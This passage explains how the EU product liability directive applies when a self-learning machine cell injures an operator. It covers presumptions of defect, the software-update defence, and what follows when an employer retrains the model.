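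The operator has to show that the cell was defective and caused the injury, but not that the builder was careless. In judging defectiveness, the court must consider the effect of the cell's ability to keep learning after sale. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

Under the directive, the court can also order the builder to disclose relevant evidence once the operator has made a plausible case. If the builder refuses, the court must presume that the cell was defective. It must also presume this if the cell breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. A finding by the market surveillance authority that the speed cap did not hold would therefore help the operator. The builder can try to rebut these presumptions.

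Under the previous product liability law, the builder could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. That defence still exists, but it does not cover defects caused by software, software updates or a lack of necessary safety updates when these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if, for example, it can still supply updates. The builder of a connected cell will therefore find it difficult to avoid liability by blaming what the cell learned after the sale. If the builder can no longer connect to the cell, it can use the defence again, but the operator can answer that the weak speed cap was there from the beginning.

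The employer's mistakes do not reduce what the builder owes the operator, although national law may let the builder recover part of the money from the employer. Whether the operator can also sue the employer depends on the country. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance normally pays instead of the employer and may then seek reimbursement from the builder.

The position changes if the employer has retrained the model without the builder's involvement. An employer that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back into use becomes a manufacturer under the liability directive too. The directive takes the meaning of "substantial" from product safety law where that law sets a threshold, which for machinery is the test in Article 3(16). That test excludes dangers that a simple fence could have removed, so the same exclusion applies to liability.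 If retraining made the cell dangerous in this way and nobody put up the fence, the employer is not a manufacturer, and the builder can argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. The operator may then have no product liability claim against either of them, and would have to rely on accident insurance or prove fault in a national court.
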